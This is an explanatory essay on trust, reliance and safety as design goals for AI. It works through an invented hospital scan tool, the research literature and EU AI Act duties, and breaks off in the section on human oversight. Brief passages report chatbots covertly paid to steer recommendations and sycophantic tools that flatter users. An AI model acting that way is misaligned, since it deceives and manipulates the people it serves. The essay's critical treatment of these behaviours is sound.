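# Trust and safety as design goals for AI systems, and how to make them measurable

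## What trust, trustworthiness, reliance and safety mean

Trust and safety are two goals that developers, buyers and regulators set for artificial intelligence (AI) systems, often in the same breath. Trust is an attitude: people who trust a system expect it to help them in a situation where they cannot be sure of the outcome and could come to harm. Safety concerns the harm itself: how likely the system is to cause it, how bad it would be, and whether that much risk is acceptable. People can trust a dangerous system and fear a safe one, so a designer who reaches one goal may still be far from the other. Both words are also too vague to test as they stand, and before anyone can check a system against them, somebody has to decide what would count as success. (Online platforms use the phrase "trust and safety" for content moderation, which is another subject.)

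In an invented example, a hospital sees 500 brain bleeds a year on head scans and has bought an AI tool that flags scans where it finds bleeding. The tool flags 480 of the bleeds and misses 20 (4%). A doctor reading the same scans without the tool misses 28 (5.6%). These are 24 of the 480 that the tool catches (5%) and 4 of the 20 that it misses (20%), since the bleeds that are hard for the tool are also harder for the doctor. The hospital requires that doctor and tool together miss at most 3%, or 15 bleeds a year, and neither meets this limit alone. The figures leave out false alarms.

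### Trust

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that some "agent" will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. This definition comes from older research on autopilots and factory controllers, and it is among those AI researchers cite most, according to *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review by Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026).

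In this definition, the "agent" can be a person or a machine, as long as it acts on someone's behalf. The goals must be the truster's own. The hospital's gardener has no reason to trust or distrust the scan tool, because none of the gardener's goals depend on it. The truster must also have something to lose and be uncertain about the outcome. A doctor who could see at a glance whether every flag was right wouldn't need to trust the tool.

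The key word in Lee and See's definition of trust is "attitude". They took it from a scheme in social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. In their summary, "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". Relying on a system means acting on its output, which an observer can see and count, whereas trust is a mental state earlier in the sequence.

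Nine years earlier, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) had given a similar definition in management research. It defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. Lee and See, who define trust as an attitude, regard this willingness as an intention, which is one step closer to action. More importantly, both accounts separate trust from acting on it. Mayer and colleagues point out that people take a risk only when they act on their trust, and propose that they do so only when their trust is greater than the risk they perceive. On that account, a doctor whose trust in the scan tool stays the same might let it decide which scans to read first but refuse to let it send a patient home.

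Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from predictability and cooperation, which can look like it. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but that doesn't make employees more willing to bring bad news. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts if a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming her. The threat of punishment removes most of the risk, so she can cooperate without trusting the colleague.

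### Trustworthiness

Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier accounts of what makes a party trustworthy, some of which listed ten factors, and reduced the factors to three. Ability is the set of skills that lets a party get results in a particular domain, so a firm may trust an analyst with its figures but not with its customers. Benevolence is a wish to do the truster good, apart from any profit in doing so. Integrity means holding to principles that the truster finds acceptable. A party devoted to profit at all costs is consistent, but only people who accept that principle would say it has integrity.

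The three can vary separately, as their example of a mentor shows. A mentor with great ability and a spotless reputation may feel no attachment to a junior colleague, and may use the junior's confession of mistakes in whatever way helps the company most. A mentor who is fond of the junior but inept could damage the junior's career while trying to help.

This account of trust was meant for people. Mayer and colleagues apply their definition only to parties whom the truster sees as acting with a will of their own, and they observe that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain without trusting the weather. Lee and See extend the idea to machines using three corresponding kinds of information. *Performance* is what the automation does, including its record so far. *Process* is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether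 people are using it as they intended.

For the scan tool, performance would include finding 480 of the 500 bleeds. Process would include whether the tool responds to blood or to something that happened to accompany blood in the scans used to develop it, such as the make of scanner in an emergency ward. Purpose would include whether the designers intended the tool for adults, if the hospital now uses it on children's scans.

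Purpose is the weakest match of the three because it stands in for benevolence, and goodwill belongs to the people behind the software. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, therefore distinguish trust in a system from trust in its supplier. Users depend on both, and they may happily use a product while distrusting the company that sells it. Some philosophers go further and hold that people can rely on a machine but never trust it, which is part of a wider dispute over whether trust is a proper design goal. Psychologically, people do seem to treat AI as something that can be trusted. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but unnatural to say "I trust the moon".

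The word "trustworthiness" is used in two senses. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, it consists of the ability, benevolence and integrity that the truster perceives, and those perceptions can be wrong. Writers on AI ethics more often mean the real properties of the system. Everett and colleagues call these two senses perceived and actual trustworthiness. The unqualified word is most useful for the actual kind, meaning the properties of a system, and of those who run it, that make trust in it deserved. Developers can build those properties, but only users can grant trust. Duenser and Douglas reviewed 172 papers that discuss trust in connection with AI ethics principles and found that authors often use "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably.

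### Reliance, and trust that fits

An office lift can illustrate the difference between trust, trustworthiness and reliance. Its cables and brakes are sound, as an inspector confirmed last month, so it is trustworthy. A woman who works on the fourteenth floor does not believe the inspection certificate, but she rides the lift every morning to avoid the stairs. She relies on the lift without trusting it. Her colleague trusts it completely but takes the stairs for exercise. An observer who inferred trust from lift use would be wrong about both of them.

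Research on automation has found the same gaps between trust and reliance. Operators may trust a system and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Lee and See emphasize the role of self-confidence. In one experiment they review, errors by a car navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. People can also report less trust in a source without relying on it less. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural preprint in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. Those participants had little at stake, so the result may not carry over to a doctor with a patient waiting. Still, it is a reason not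 to treat what people say about trust as a forecast of what they will do.

More trust is not always better, because trust can be misplaced. Lee and See call trust *calibrated* when it matches what the automation can do, *overtrust* when it exceeds that capability, and *distrust* when it falls short. Good calibration on average may not be enough. They add *resolution*, how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability, and *specificity*, whether the trust attaches to a particular function or moment or only to the system as a whole. A doctor who thinks the scan tool is "about 96% reliable" is right on average, but if its 20 misses were mostly bleeds of one kind, the doctor would trust it too much on those and slightly too little on everything else.

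*Appropriate reliance* means following a system when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. *Overreliance* is following wrong output, and *underreliance* is rejecting right output. Calibrated trust makes appropriate reliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because people's behaviour doesn't depend only on how much they trust the system.

### Safety

Safety engineers usually define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". This definition appears in *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, issued for people who write technical standards. In everyday speech, "safe" means that something will not hurt anybody, but safety engineers consider this a misunderstanding because hardly anything would qualify. Their definition relies on four other terms, and the hospital provides an example of each.

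- **Harm** is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A patient dies, or loses the power of speech, because treatment came too late.
- A **hazard** is a potential source of harm. Here it is the tool's failure to flag a scan that does show a bleed.
- **Risk** combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on more than the tool's error rate, since it includes the chance that someone avoids or limits the harm. A nurse may notice that the patient is getting drowsier and ask for a second look.
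- **Residual risk** is what remains after protective measures. Suppose the doctor accepts every correct flag and reads the unflagged scans as carefully as before. The pair will still miss 4 bleeds a year.

Some risk therefore always remains, and the definition of safety depends on what counts as "tolerable". ISO/IEC define tolerable risk by the current values of society, and they list cost effectiveness and the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable among the factors that help determine it. Electropedia's *safety* (2023), an entry in an online vocabulary of electrical engineering, adds in a note that people should define the limit of tolerable risk case by case. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the risk-management standard for medical device manufacturers, likewise requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify an acceptable level.

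So a claim that something is safe depends partly on fact, here the number of bleeds the hospital misses, and partly on a choice, here the 3% limit, which is the hospital's *risk acceptability criterion*. With 12 missed bleeds a year, the hospital would count as safe by its own criterion, but a neighbour with identical results and a 2% limit would not. Habli (2025) argues in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* that the people who bear the risk, or representatives they trust, should help set the limit.

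Habli also argues that safety belongs to a whole system in its setting, which includes other software, equipment, staff and the pressures on them. Whether an algorithm's errors harm patients depends on who reads its output, how tired they are, and whether the hospital bought the tool to make up for having fewer doctors. This is why the hospital's limit applies to the doctor and the tool together.

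The phrase "AI safety" often has a much broader meaning than this. *The terminology of AI regulation*, by Coleman, Baldridge and Demanuele at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, finds no consistent definition of it in research or regulation. It can include alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, and the American executive order of October 2023 applied it to harms ranging from breaches of intellectual property to nuclear and biological threats. Habli prefers a definition close to the engineers', "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", and mainly means physical and psychological harm. He considers discrimination, misinformation and damage to democratic institutions serious whatever they are called, and wants safety work to take account of them where they are relevant to it. The narrower sense is enough for the scan tool and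 is more useful for design, if only because engineers already have methods for it.

Being safe also differs from feeling safe. Coleman and colleagues conclude that technical and psychosocial safety are distinct, using the example of the full-body scanners that airports introduced in the 2000s. The scanners served the technical goal of keeping flights secure, but many passengers experienced them as an intimate intrusion. A passenger who objects to the loss of privacy need not be any more afraid of a bomb than before, and a count of weapons found would leave out that harm. Some people who report feeling unsafe are mistaken about the risk, while others are responding to a harm that the safety assessment omitted.

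### Trusted or not, safe or not

Trust and safety vary separately, and all four combinations occur.

| | Safe | Not safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted** | The office lift, for the colleague who never gives it a thought | An autopilot that flies into the ground while the pilots leave it in control |
| **Not trusted** | The same lift, for the woman holding the handrail | A lift with a frayed cable that the whole building avoids |

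The upper right cell is the dangerous one, and Lee and See open their review with two cases of it. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, an automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Under Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance, the crews' inaction is reliance, which can be observed. It is plausible to infer that trust caused it, but inattention or heavy workload could produce the same behaviour.

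Lee and See give a partial example for the lower left cell. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost part of the benefit. Lee and See report this loss of usefulness but give no accident record for the controllers, so the table uses the lift instead.

Separate concepts can still affect each other in practice, and in the hospital they do, because the doctor's reliance on the tool changes how many bleeds go unnoticed. The tool is the same in each of these cases, with its 480 hits and 20 misses:

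- A doctor who trusts it so completely that its silence settles the matter misses all 20 of the bleeds it misses. That is over the limit of 15.
- A doctor who distrusts it and ignores it misses 28, the same number as with no tool at all.
- A doctor who accepts its correct flags and keeps reading the other scans properly misses 4.

The software is the same in the best and worst of these results. A hospital that tested only the tool would find the same 4% miss rate every time and would not learn whether it met its own limit.

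### From goals to requirements

To make either goal usable, engineers turn it into requirements. A *requirement* is a statement of what a system must do or be, written so that someone can check whether the system meets it. "The tool must be safe" is too vague to check, but "Doctor and tool together miss no more than 15 of the 500 bleeds in a year" can be checked, given an agreed way of finding out later which patients had a bleed. *Operationalising* a goal means replacing an abstraction with things that people can observe and count, which usually leaves out part of the original goal. The hospital cares about injured patients but counts missed bleeds because they are easier to establish, although some do no lasting damage and others kill.

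ISO/IEC similarly advise standards writers to avoid "safe" and "safety" as adjectives wherever possible and to name the objective instead. For example, a safety helmet becomes a "protective helmet", and a safe floor-covering becomes a "slip resistant floor-covering".

Trust is harder to treat this way. Mayer and colleagues say any talk of trust should be qualified by the question "trust them to do what?" "Doctors must trust the tool" does not specify whether they must trust it to find large bleeds, find all bleeds, or rule bleeding out. Even when that is specified, trust is a willingness, which an observer cannot see, and Mayer and colleagues call it the most troublesome part of their model to measure. They recommend a survey to measure the willingness and a record of actual behaviour to measure the risk-taking, with checking up on the other party counted as a sign that someone is *not* taking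 the risk. Everett and colleagues note that many questionnaires fail to separate trust from perceived reliability because they ask about both on a single scale.

The hospital would therefore measure separately what doctors say they would leave to the tool and how often they follow it when it is right and when it is wrong. Only the second directly affects the number of missed bleeds.

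## Deciding whether to design for trust, trustworthiness or safety

A hospital that can measure how much its doctors trust the scan tool and how many bleeds go undetected still has to decide which to make the project's goal. With money for one more improvement, it could train doctors in when to believe the tool or pay for work on the tool itself. Researchers disagree about which goal should come first, and some think trust in a machine makes no sense as a goal. The choice is difficult partly because trust and safety work differently as targets.

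| | Trust as the goal | Safety as the goal |
|---|---|---|
| What people measure | Users' attitudes, and how far they rely on the system | The probability and severity of harm |
| Who judges | Each user | Whoever sets the acceptable limit, and whoever checks results against it |
| Direction | Match a level, since too much is also a fault | Reduce a quantity, at least to the limit |
| Whose position counts | People who choose whether to follow the system | Everyone it could harm, bystanders included |
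| Useful evidence | What users say and do, especially when the system is wrong | Tests, incident records and analysis of how harm could arise |
| How failure shows | Disuse, or wrong output that nobody questions | Injury or damage, sometimes long afterwards |

The difference that causes the most trouble in practice is that more trust is not always better. In the hospital, missed bleeds fall as the doctor starts to accept the tool's correct flags, then rise again if the doctor also stops reading the unflagged scans. A manager told to raise trust would keep raising it past the point where the fewest bleeds are missed. The manager might not notice, because a department that defers to the tool on every scan has excellent usage statistics. Too little trust is easier to spot, since people complain about the tool or stop opening it.

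Less risk is better, other things being equal, but often they aren't. The US National Science Foundation's *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) points out that safety can consist of several criteria that conflict or can't be measured on one scale. For example, a car that brakes harder for pedestrians may hurt its passengers. A system can also be safe but useless. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates safety properties, which rule out states that could cause unacceptable harm, from progress properties, which concern how well the system achieves its goals and serves its users. A self-driving car that never leaves the garage does very well on the safety properties but transports no one. The hospital can't achieve safety by leaving the tool unused, because a doctor working without it is already over the limit.

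Designing for users' trust also leaves out everyone who isn't a user. Everett and colleagues review findings that people trust self-driving cars that protect their passengers more than cars that protect pedestrians. A manufacturer that aimed only for its customers' trust would have some reason to build the car that is worse for pedestrians.

### Raising trust so that people use the system

The usual reason for wanting more trust is that people won't use what they don't trust. Stanton and Jensen (2021) made this case in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence (Draft)*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They accepted that accuracy, reliability and explainability are necessary, but argued that meeting such requirements won't ensure widespread adoption, because the user decides whether to trust the system. NIST withdrew the draft in January 2023, so it is not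 official guidance, but the argument is still common. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), for example, says that systems that are trustworthy, reliable and secure by design give people the confidence to adopt AI. Assaad, in *What does it mean for AI to be ‘trustworthy’?*, gives the example of drones with AI, which can reach parts of a fire too dangerous for people but have been adopted slowly because communities don't trust them.

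The argument depends on trust driving use, and the evidence for that is thin. The Partnership on AI's *Human-AI Collaboration Trust Literature Review* covers 78 articles and calls the link between trust and adoption "tenuous at best", since people often use technologies they don't trust. Most of the articles assumed that the link exists and that more trust is better. The reviewers tagged 50 of the 78 as dealing with promoting trust and only 13 as dealing with what changes once trust is present. A weakness of the review is that it used articles submitted by people in the field instead of a systematic search, and it doesn't estimate how strong the link is. But it fits with research that Everett and colleagues describe, in which people say they trust a system and then don't use it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious or the risk seems high.

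"Trust in AI" is also too broad a target. Everett and colleagues cite a global survey of 48,340 people in which almost half were willing to trust AI overall, but respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI (systems that produce text or images) or AI in human resources. A campaign that raised overall trust might not raise trust in a particular tool.

Adoption matters to the hospital because the tool can't prevent misses if nobody opens it. But the hospital ultimately needs doctors to act on correct flags. It might achieve that without changing anyone's attitude, for instance by making the tool quicker to open or by requiring a second look at every flagged scan.

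### Matching trust to the system

Designing for calibrated trust means trying to prevent users from trusting a system too much as well as too little. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues survey work on this goal in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025) suggests telling users how safe and secure the system is and assuring them that the assessment is trustworthy. Users' trust should then depend partly on the system's safety. The model's lowest maturity level describes a system whose safety and security nobody has formally considered.

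On this view, distrust can be the right response. The Partnership on AI says researchers have paid little attention to the value of distrust. It gives the example of malware that imitates how a target's closest friends write, which nobody should want people to trust more. The Partnership proposes that people should be able to work out for themselves which AI to trust, for what, and in which circumstances.

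In the hospital, calibration doesn't have to be perfect. Careful reading catches 16 of the 20 bleeds that the tool misses, but a doctor who accepts every correct flag needs to catch only 5 of them to stay within the limit of 15. So the doctor can be somewhat too relaxed about unflagged scans without breaching the limit, and the hospital can estimate roughly by how much.

But calibration only brings users' trust into line with how well the system works, which helps little if the system works badly. If the tool found hardly any bleeds, a perfectly calibrated doctor would ignore it, and the hospital would again miss 28 bleeds. Designers who aim for calibration also assume that people should be using the system. Everett and colleagues imagine a proprietary AI that teaches and marks assignments as well as human teachers do. Parents could trust it exactly as much as it deserves and still not want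 it to replace the teachers.

### Making the system deserve trust

In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher O'Neill rejects more trust as a goal, citing Bernard Madoff's investors, who had plenty of trust and lost their savings. "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life," she says. She would rather people place and refuse trust intelligently. This resembles calibration, but she gives priority to whether the party is trustworthy.

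Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture on trust and audit, gives a practical reason to put trustworthiness before trust: nobody can obtain trust directly. Misplaced trust also has no value to the person who places it, though it can be very valuable to a swindler. A developer should therefore work on what it controls, which is whether its system deserves trust. Everett and colleagues agree that it matters more for AI to be trustworthy than to be trusted, but they warn that trustworthiness need not produce trust. For example, studies have given mixed results on whether people trust a system more once they can see how it works, although many developers expect them to.

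Beth Coleman's research group at the University of Toronto considers the institutions around an AI system as well as the system itself. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI & Trust Working Group* page, trust in AI partly reflects public confidence in the bodies that deploy and oversee it. In a white paper that sets out six principles, the group argues that reliable performance alone is not enough. The group is less single-minded than O'Neill, since it also asks how systems can "earn and maintain human trust" and still hopes for trust, as long as the system and its institutions have earned it.

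The hospital's figures partly support O'Neill's priority. Suppose a better tool missed only 10 bleeds a year. A doctor who always deferred to it would keep the hospital within its limit, even without training in calibration. But a doctor who ignored it would still miss 28, so a trustworthy tool prevents harm only if somebody acts on its output.

Developers also have to ask what the system should be trustworthy *for*. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, describes one targeting system that reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles but ignores nearby civilians, and another that strikes less reliably because its designers built in restraint. Wood thinks it is a mistake to ask which is more trustworthy overall, because performance trust (whether a system is capable and reliable) is separate from moral trust (whether it is sincere and ethical). Trust also depends on the mission. An army fighting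 another army might trust a highly lethal drone that peacekeepers would find deeply untrustworthy.

### Whether trust is the wrong word for machines

All of this assumes that a machine can be trustworthy. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that wrote the European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, called the guiding idea "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues for that conclusion. According to Ryan, someone who trusts another person to do something has confidence in them, believes they are competent, and is vulnerable to what they do. AI can meet those conditions. But trust also brings the possibility of betrayal, and it rests on a belief that the other person will act out of goodwill or out of a commitment for which others can hold them responsible.

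Ryan argues that machines can't be trusted because they can't betray anyone. A lift that is out of order disappoints people but doesn't betray them. He borrows an example about a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him and he could disappoint them, but he can't betray their trust because they never trusted him. Some philosophers define trust as a rational prediction of what someone will do, whatever their motive. AI can meet that definition, but Ryan says the definition describes reliance, not trust. He would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" and ask for trustworthiness from the organisations that build and use it.

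Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, reaches a similar view from an engineering perspective. She defines trust as a relationship between peers and says no human should *need* to trust an AI system. Developers can establish how likely the system is to do its task, and they can record who wrote the code, what data they used and how they tested it. Courts can then hold the manufacturer or operator liable. Assaad partly agrees, saying that trust in a machine is a matter of how reliably and safely people can use it for its intended purpose. But she still wants a "Goldilocks" amount of trust, neither too much nor too little, and criticizes governments for promoting trustworthy AI without defining trust.

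Bryson is right about accountability, but knowing a system's error rate doesn't remove the need for something like trust. In one of her BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill says that people don't need trust where they have guarantees or proofs, and that they need it because all guarantees are incomplete. Knowing that the tool misses 4% of bleeds gives the doctor a very incomplete guarantee about any one patient, because the doctor still doesn't know whether it has missed one on the current scan.

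The dispute over the word "trustworthy" stems from a worry that people will blame the machine and excuse its makers. Lewis, Marsh and Pitt observe that those who market AI as trustworthy often also say that its creators can't control it once it ships, and they call this an evasion of responsibility. Everett and colleagues cite a simulated drone-strike task in which people felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI assisted them. The task tested the effect of AI assistance, not of the word "trustworthy", so the result supports naming a responsible person more than it supports changing the vocabulary.

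Philosophers who want to keep the word have several replies. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) reports one by Simion and Kelp, who define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. On their account, an artefact has some functions from its design and some from the history that explains why people keep using it. Each function brings norms that the artefact is in a sense "obliged" to follow. A scan tool that fails to find bleeds therefore falls short of a norm, even though it has no motives. Ryan could answer that a blunt knife also falls short of a norm, yet nobody feels betrayed by it.

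The most useful reply for designers comes from Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*. They start from what people want the phrase "trustworthy AI" to do. Only one of the seven requirements in the European guidelines is technical robustness and safety; the others include human oversight, privacy, transparency, fairness and accountability. Their example is software that detects skin cancer. In tests, such systems match doctors and often outperform them, but some do significantly worse on dark skin, and it is virtually impossible to reconstruct how they reached a diagnosis. There are also the questions of who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis and how far a diagnosis should determine treatment. Zanotti and colleagues conclude that reliability is necessary but leaves out the values that designers build in, intentionally or not. They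 would keep trust in AI separate from trust between people, though both apply when the truster is at risk and both require reliability and something more.

A defender of reliability could account for part of this example. Software that does worse on dark skin is less reliable for those patients, and developers can detect this by testing each group separately. Opacity and responsibility are harder to account for, because error rates, even when broken down by group, do not show who must answer for a mistake. Ryan would assign those duties to the people and organisations behind the software, while Zanotti and colleagues would count them towards trustworthy AI. For someone writing requirements, recording the duties and naming a person responsible for each matters more than how they are classified.

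Zanotti and colleagues also discuss a definition by Ferrario and colleagues that doesn't involve motives and is easy to apply. A physician trusts a medical AI if they are willing to rely on it without seeking further information about whether it can do the job. By that definition, the doctor who misses only 4 bleeds trusts the tool when it flags a bleed but not when it flags nothing. In a training course, teaching doctors to do the same would be much better than telling them to "trust the tool".

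### Friends and services

In *AI and Trust*, the security specialist Schneier thinks much of the confusion comes from using one word for two things. *Interpersonal trust* is trust in a friend's intentions and character. *Social trust* is confidence in how strangers and organisations will behave, which Schneier says amounts to reliability and predictability. For example, you can ask a friend to take a parcel across town or pay the post office to do it. Morals and reputation keep the friend honest, but the post office relies mainly on laws and security technology, which is why only the post office can handle a whole country's parcels.

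People regularly mistake services for friends, and companies profit from this. Schneier expects AI to make the problem worse, because a system that talks like a person invites people to treat it as one. When a chatbot recommends a hotel, the user can't tell whether it is the best deal or whether the AI company took a payment to recommend it. He calls such systems "double agents". He proposes regulating the companies that control AI, including by imposing duties like those that require doctors and lawyers to act in their clients' interests.

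Ryan would call what Schneier calls social trust "reliance", but both want companies to be accountable. Schneier's distinction matters to designers because a warm voice and a friendly manner can raise interpersonal trust without making the service any more reliable. Everett and colleagues mention a preprint in which people rated "sycophantic" AI tools, which flatter users or agree with them, as more intelligent and more moral. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks why interacting with such systems feels so safe when it is still so risky, and recommends "hopeful skepticism" in place of trust.

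### Trust as a moral relationship

*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) treats trust as a relationship that people live through over time, in which the more powerful side owes honesty, respect and responsiveness. It draws on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. The paper denies that trustworthiness is a property a system can have by meeting standards. A developer could pass every audit and still fail the people its system affects, for example by giving patients explanations that satisfy a regulator but mean nothing to them. People who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may have good reason to distrust a system that complies with every rule. Amugongo and colleagues regard that mistrust as a legitimate response to injustice, not a fault for designers to correct.

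They also describe what developers should do about it, with the example of a tool that advises on antibiotic prescriptions. Clinicians, pharmacists and patients would join the developers before anyone set the goals, and would help choose the data. Together they would define success, perhaps as fewer inappropriate prescriptions without slower treatment, and watch for side effects such as staff paying less attention to alerts. After release, a committee representing all these groups would review the tool's performance, and developers could return to an earlier version if an update introduced errors.

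Most of these proposals become criteria once people agree on them, so they add to a list of requirements more than they replace it. But a list can't ensure that the right people write it. Habli reaches the same conclusion from concerns about safety, arguing that those who bear a risk should have a say in its limit. Amugongo and colleagues offer a worked scenario, not a trial, so there is no evidence yet that their process makes care safer. A good relationship with patients doesn't ensure that bleeds are found, either. A hospital that had properly consulted patients on the 3% limit would still fail them if it went on missing 28 bleeds a year.

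### Choosing the goal

Based on these arguments, the first question should probably be who can catch a wrong output before it does harm, though they don't show that one goal is best for every system.

When an expert operator can catch the system's errors, the safety limit should come first, and calibrated trust is the main way to stay within it. The hospital's doctor has the scan as well as the tool's result, and the skill to disagree with it. Wood suggests that people who use AI in medicine or war should think of themselves less as users than as "handlers" who, like people who work with dogs, know the system's strengths and limits and stay responsible for what happens. Raising trust makes sense here only if experts are neglecting a tool that has proved reliable. But even an expert can't catch many errors with two seconds to decide or no information apart from the system's output, and in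 those cases designers should plan as if the user were a layperson.

A layperson who asks an app about a headache usually can't check the answer, so designers can't depend on users to calibrate their trust. The goal should be a trustworthy system and supplier, with harm kept low even when users trust the system too much. The National Science Foundation workshop's report likewise says that designers must assume users will make errors and use systems in unintended ways, and that the system should not cause harm whatever they do. The Partnership on AI adds that people without technical knowledge may rely on a general feeling about institutions, which makes the supplier's conduct part of what they depend on. Designers should still make sure the product doesn't encourage more trust than it deserves. They should accept that an app may lose some users if it states its limits plainly and doesn't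 pose as a friend.

Some people are affected by a system they never use. Zanotti and colleagues mention COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Too high an estimate can lead to an excessively harsh sentence, and too low an estimate could put the public at risk. Neither the defendant nor the public decides whether to rely on the estimate, so calibrating their trust would not protect them. For them, the goal should be safety, defined broadly enough to cover harms like an unjust sentence. Someone should also have to answer for errors, and the people affected should have a say in what counts as acceptable. If they distrust the system, designers should look for harms the safety assessment has missed.

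Many systems affect more than one of these groups. An expert operates the hospital's tool, but the person it can harm is a patient, who may be unconscious during the scan. The hospital should therefore set the limit of 15 missed bleeds with patients' interests in mind, then work out how doctors should rely on the tool to meet it. It doesn't need a target for patients' trust in the tool. If a redesign made doctors like the tool much more but raised the number of missed bleeds from 12 to 16, the hospital should reject it.

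## Finding the requirements that laws and standards set

The hospital chose its own limit of 15 missed bleeds a year, but some requirements on the scan tool come from outside. A team should find these before it writes any of its own, because a legal duty may rule out a design or call for a test that nobody has budgeted for. Suppose the hospital is in the European Union, where the main law on AI is the AI Act. The team would need to know:

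- whether it is the *provider*, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, or the *deployer*, which uses it. The tool's supplier is the provider here and the hospital is the deployer.
- what the tool's intended purpose is. The supplier's advertising counts towards this as well as its instructions, so a brochure promising that the tool can rule out bleeding makes ruling out bleeding part of the purpose.
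- which risk category the tool falls into, since the category determines the duties and the date they start.
- which other laws cover the same product, in this case the law on medical devices.
- which technical standards exist, even in draft, to turn general duties into steps that people can check.
- whether any of these sources sets a numerical limit. The AI Act sets none for a tool like this, so the team has to supply the number and defend it.

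The first two points rely on definitions in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 1 of the EU AI Act gives the law's purpose as to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" while ensuring a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission makes a bolder promise on *AI Act*, its web page introducing the law, that Europeans "can trust what AI has to offer". Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, found "trust" and related words more than 20 times in the legislation. The Act defines risk much as safety engineers do, but it does not define "trustworthy".

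The Act bans a few uses of AI and puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The scan tool would almost certainly be high-risk, because the class includes AI that is itself a medical device if an outside body must assess it before sale.

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process for as long as the system exists. Under the current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must estimate these risks for normal use and foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and revise the analysis as data come in from actual use. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

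The Act defines foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. If the scan tool's instructions tell doctors to read every scan, a doctor who stops reading the unflagged ones is misusing the tool in a foreseeable way. The supplier's analysis should therefore include the case in which the hospital misses 20 bleeds as well as the case in which it misses 4.

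Article 9 requires that the risk remaining after the provider has taken its measures "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall, but it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or who judges. *Medical devices*, the ISO standard, also leaves the level open. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* connects the phrase to an older principle in safety law, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". On that reading, meeting a limit isn't always enough. If the hospital were missing 12 bleeds a year and a cheap change to the software would reduce that to 6, the supplier should make the change even though 12 is already under the limit. The text of Article 9 supports this reading, since it requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. Providers then use other controls for risks that design can't eliminate,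 and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

Providers must also test the system before they sell it, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand. This prevents a supplier from setting the target at 4% after seeing a 4% miss rate. But a supplier could probably comply by setting a threshold for the tool alone, whereas the hospital's limit applies to the doctor and the tool together. Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If the hospital cut its staff because it had bought the tool, the supplier could warn against this but could do little to reduce the risk through design. The hospital has to set its own requirement for that risk.

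### Human oversight and the warning about overreliance

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for faults, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider can build measures for this into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

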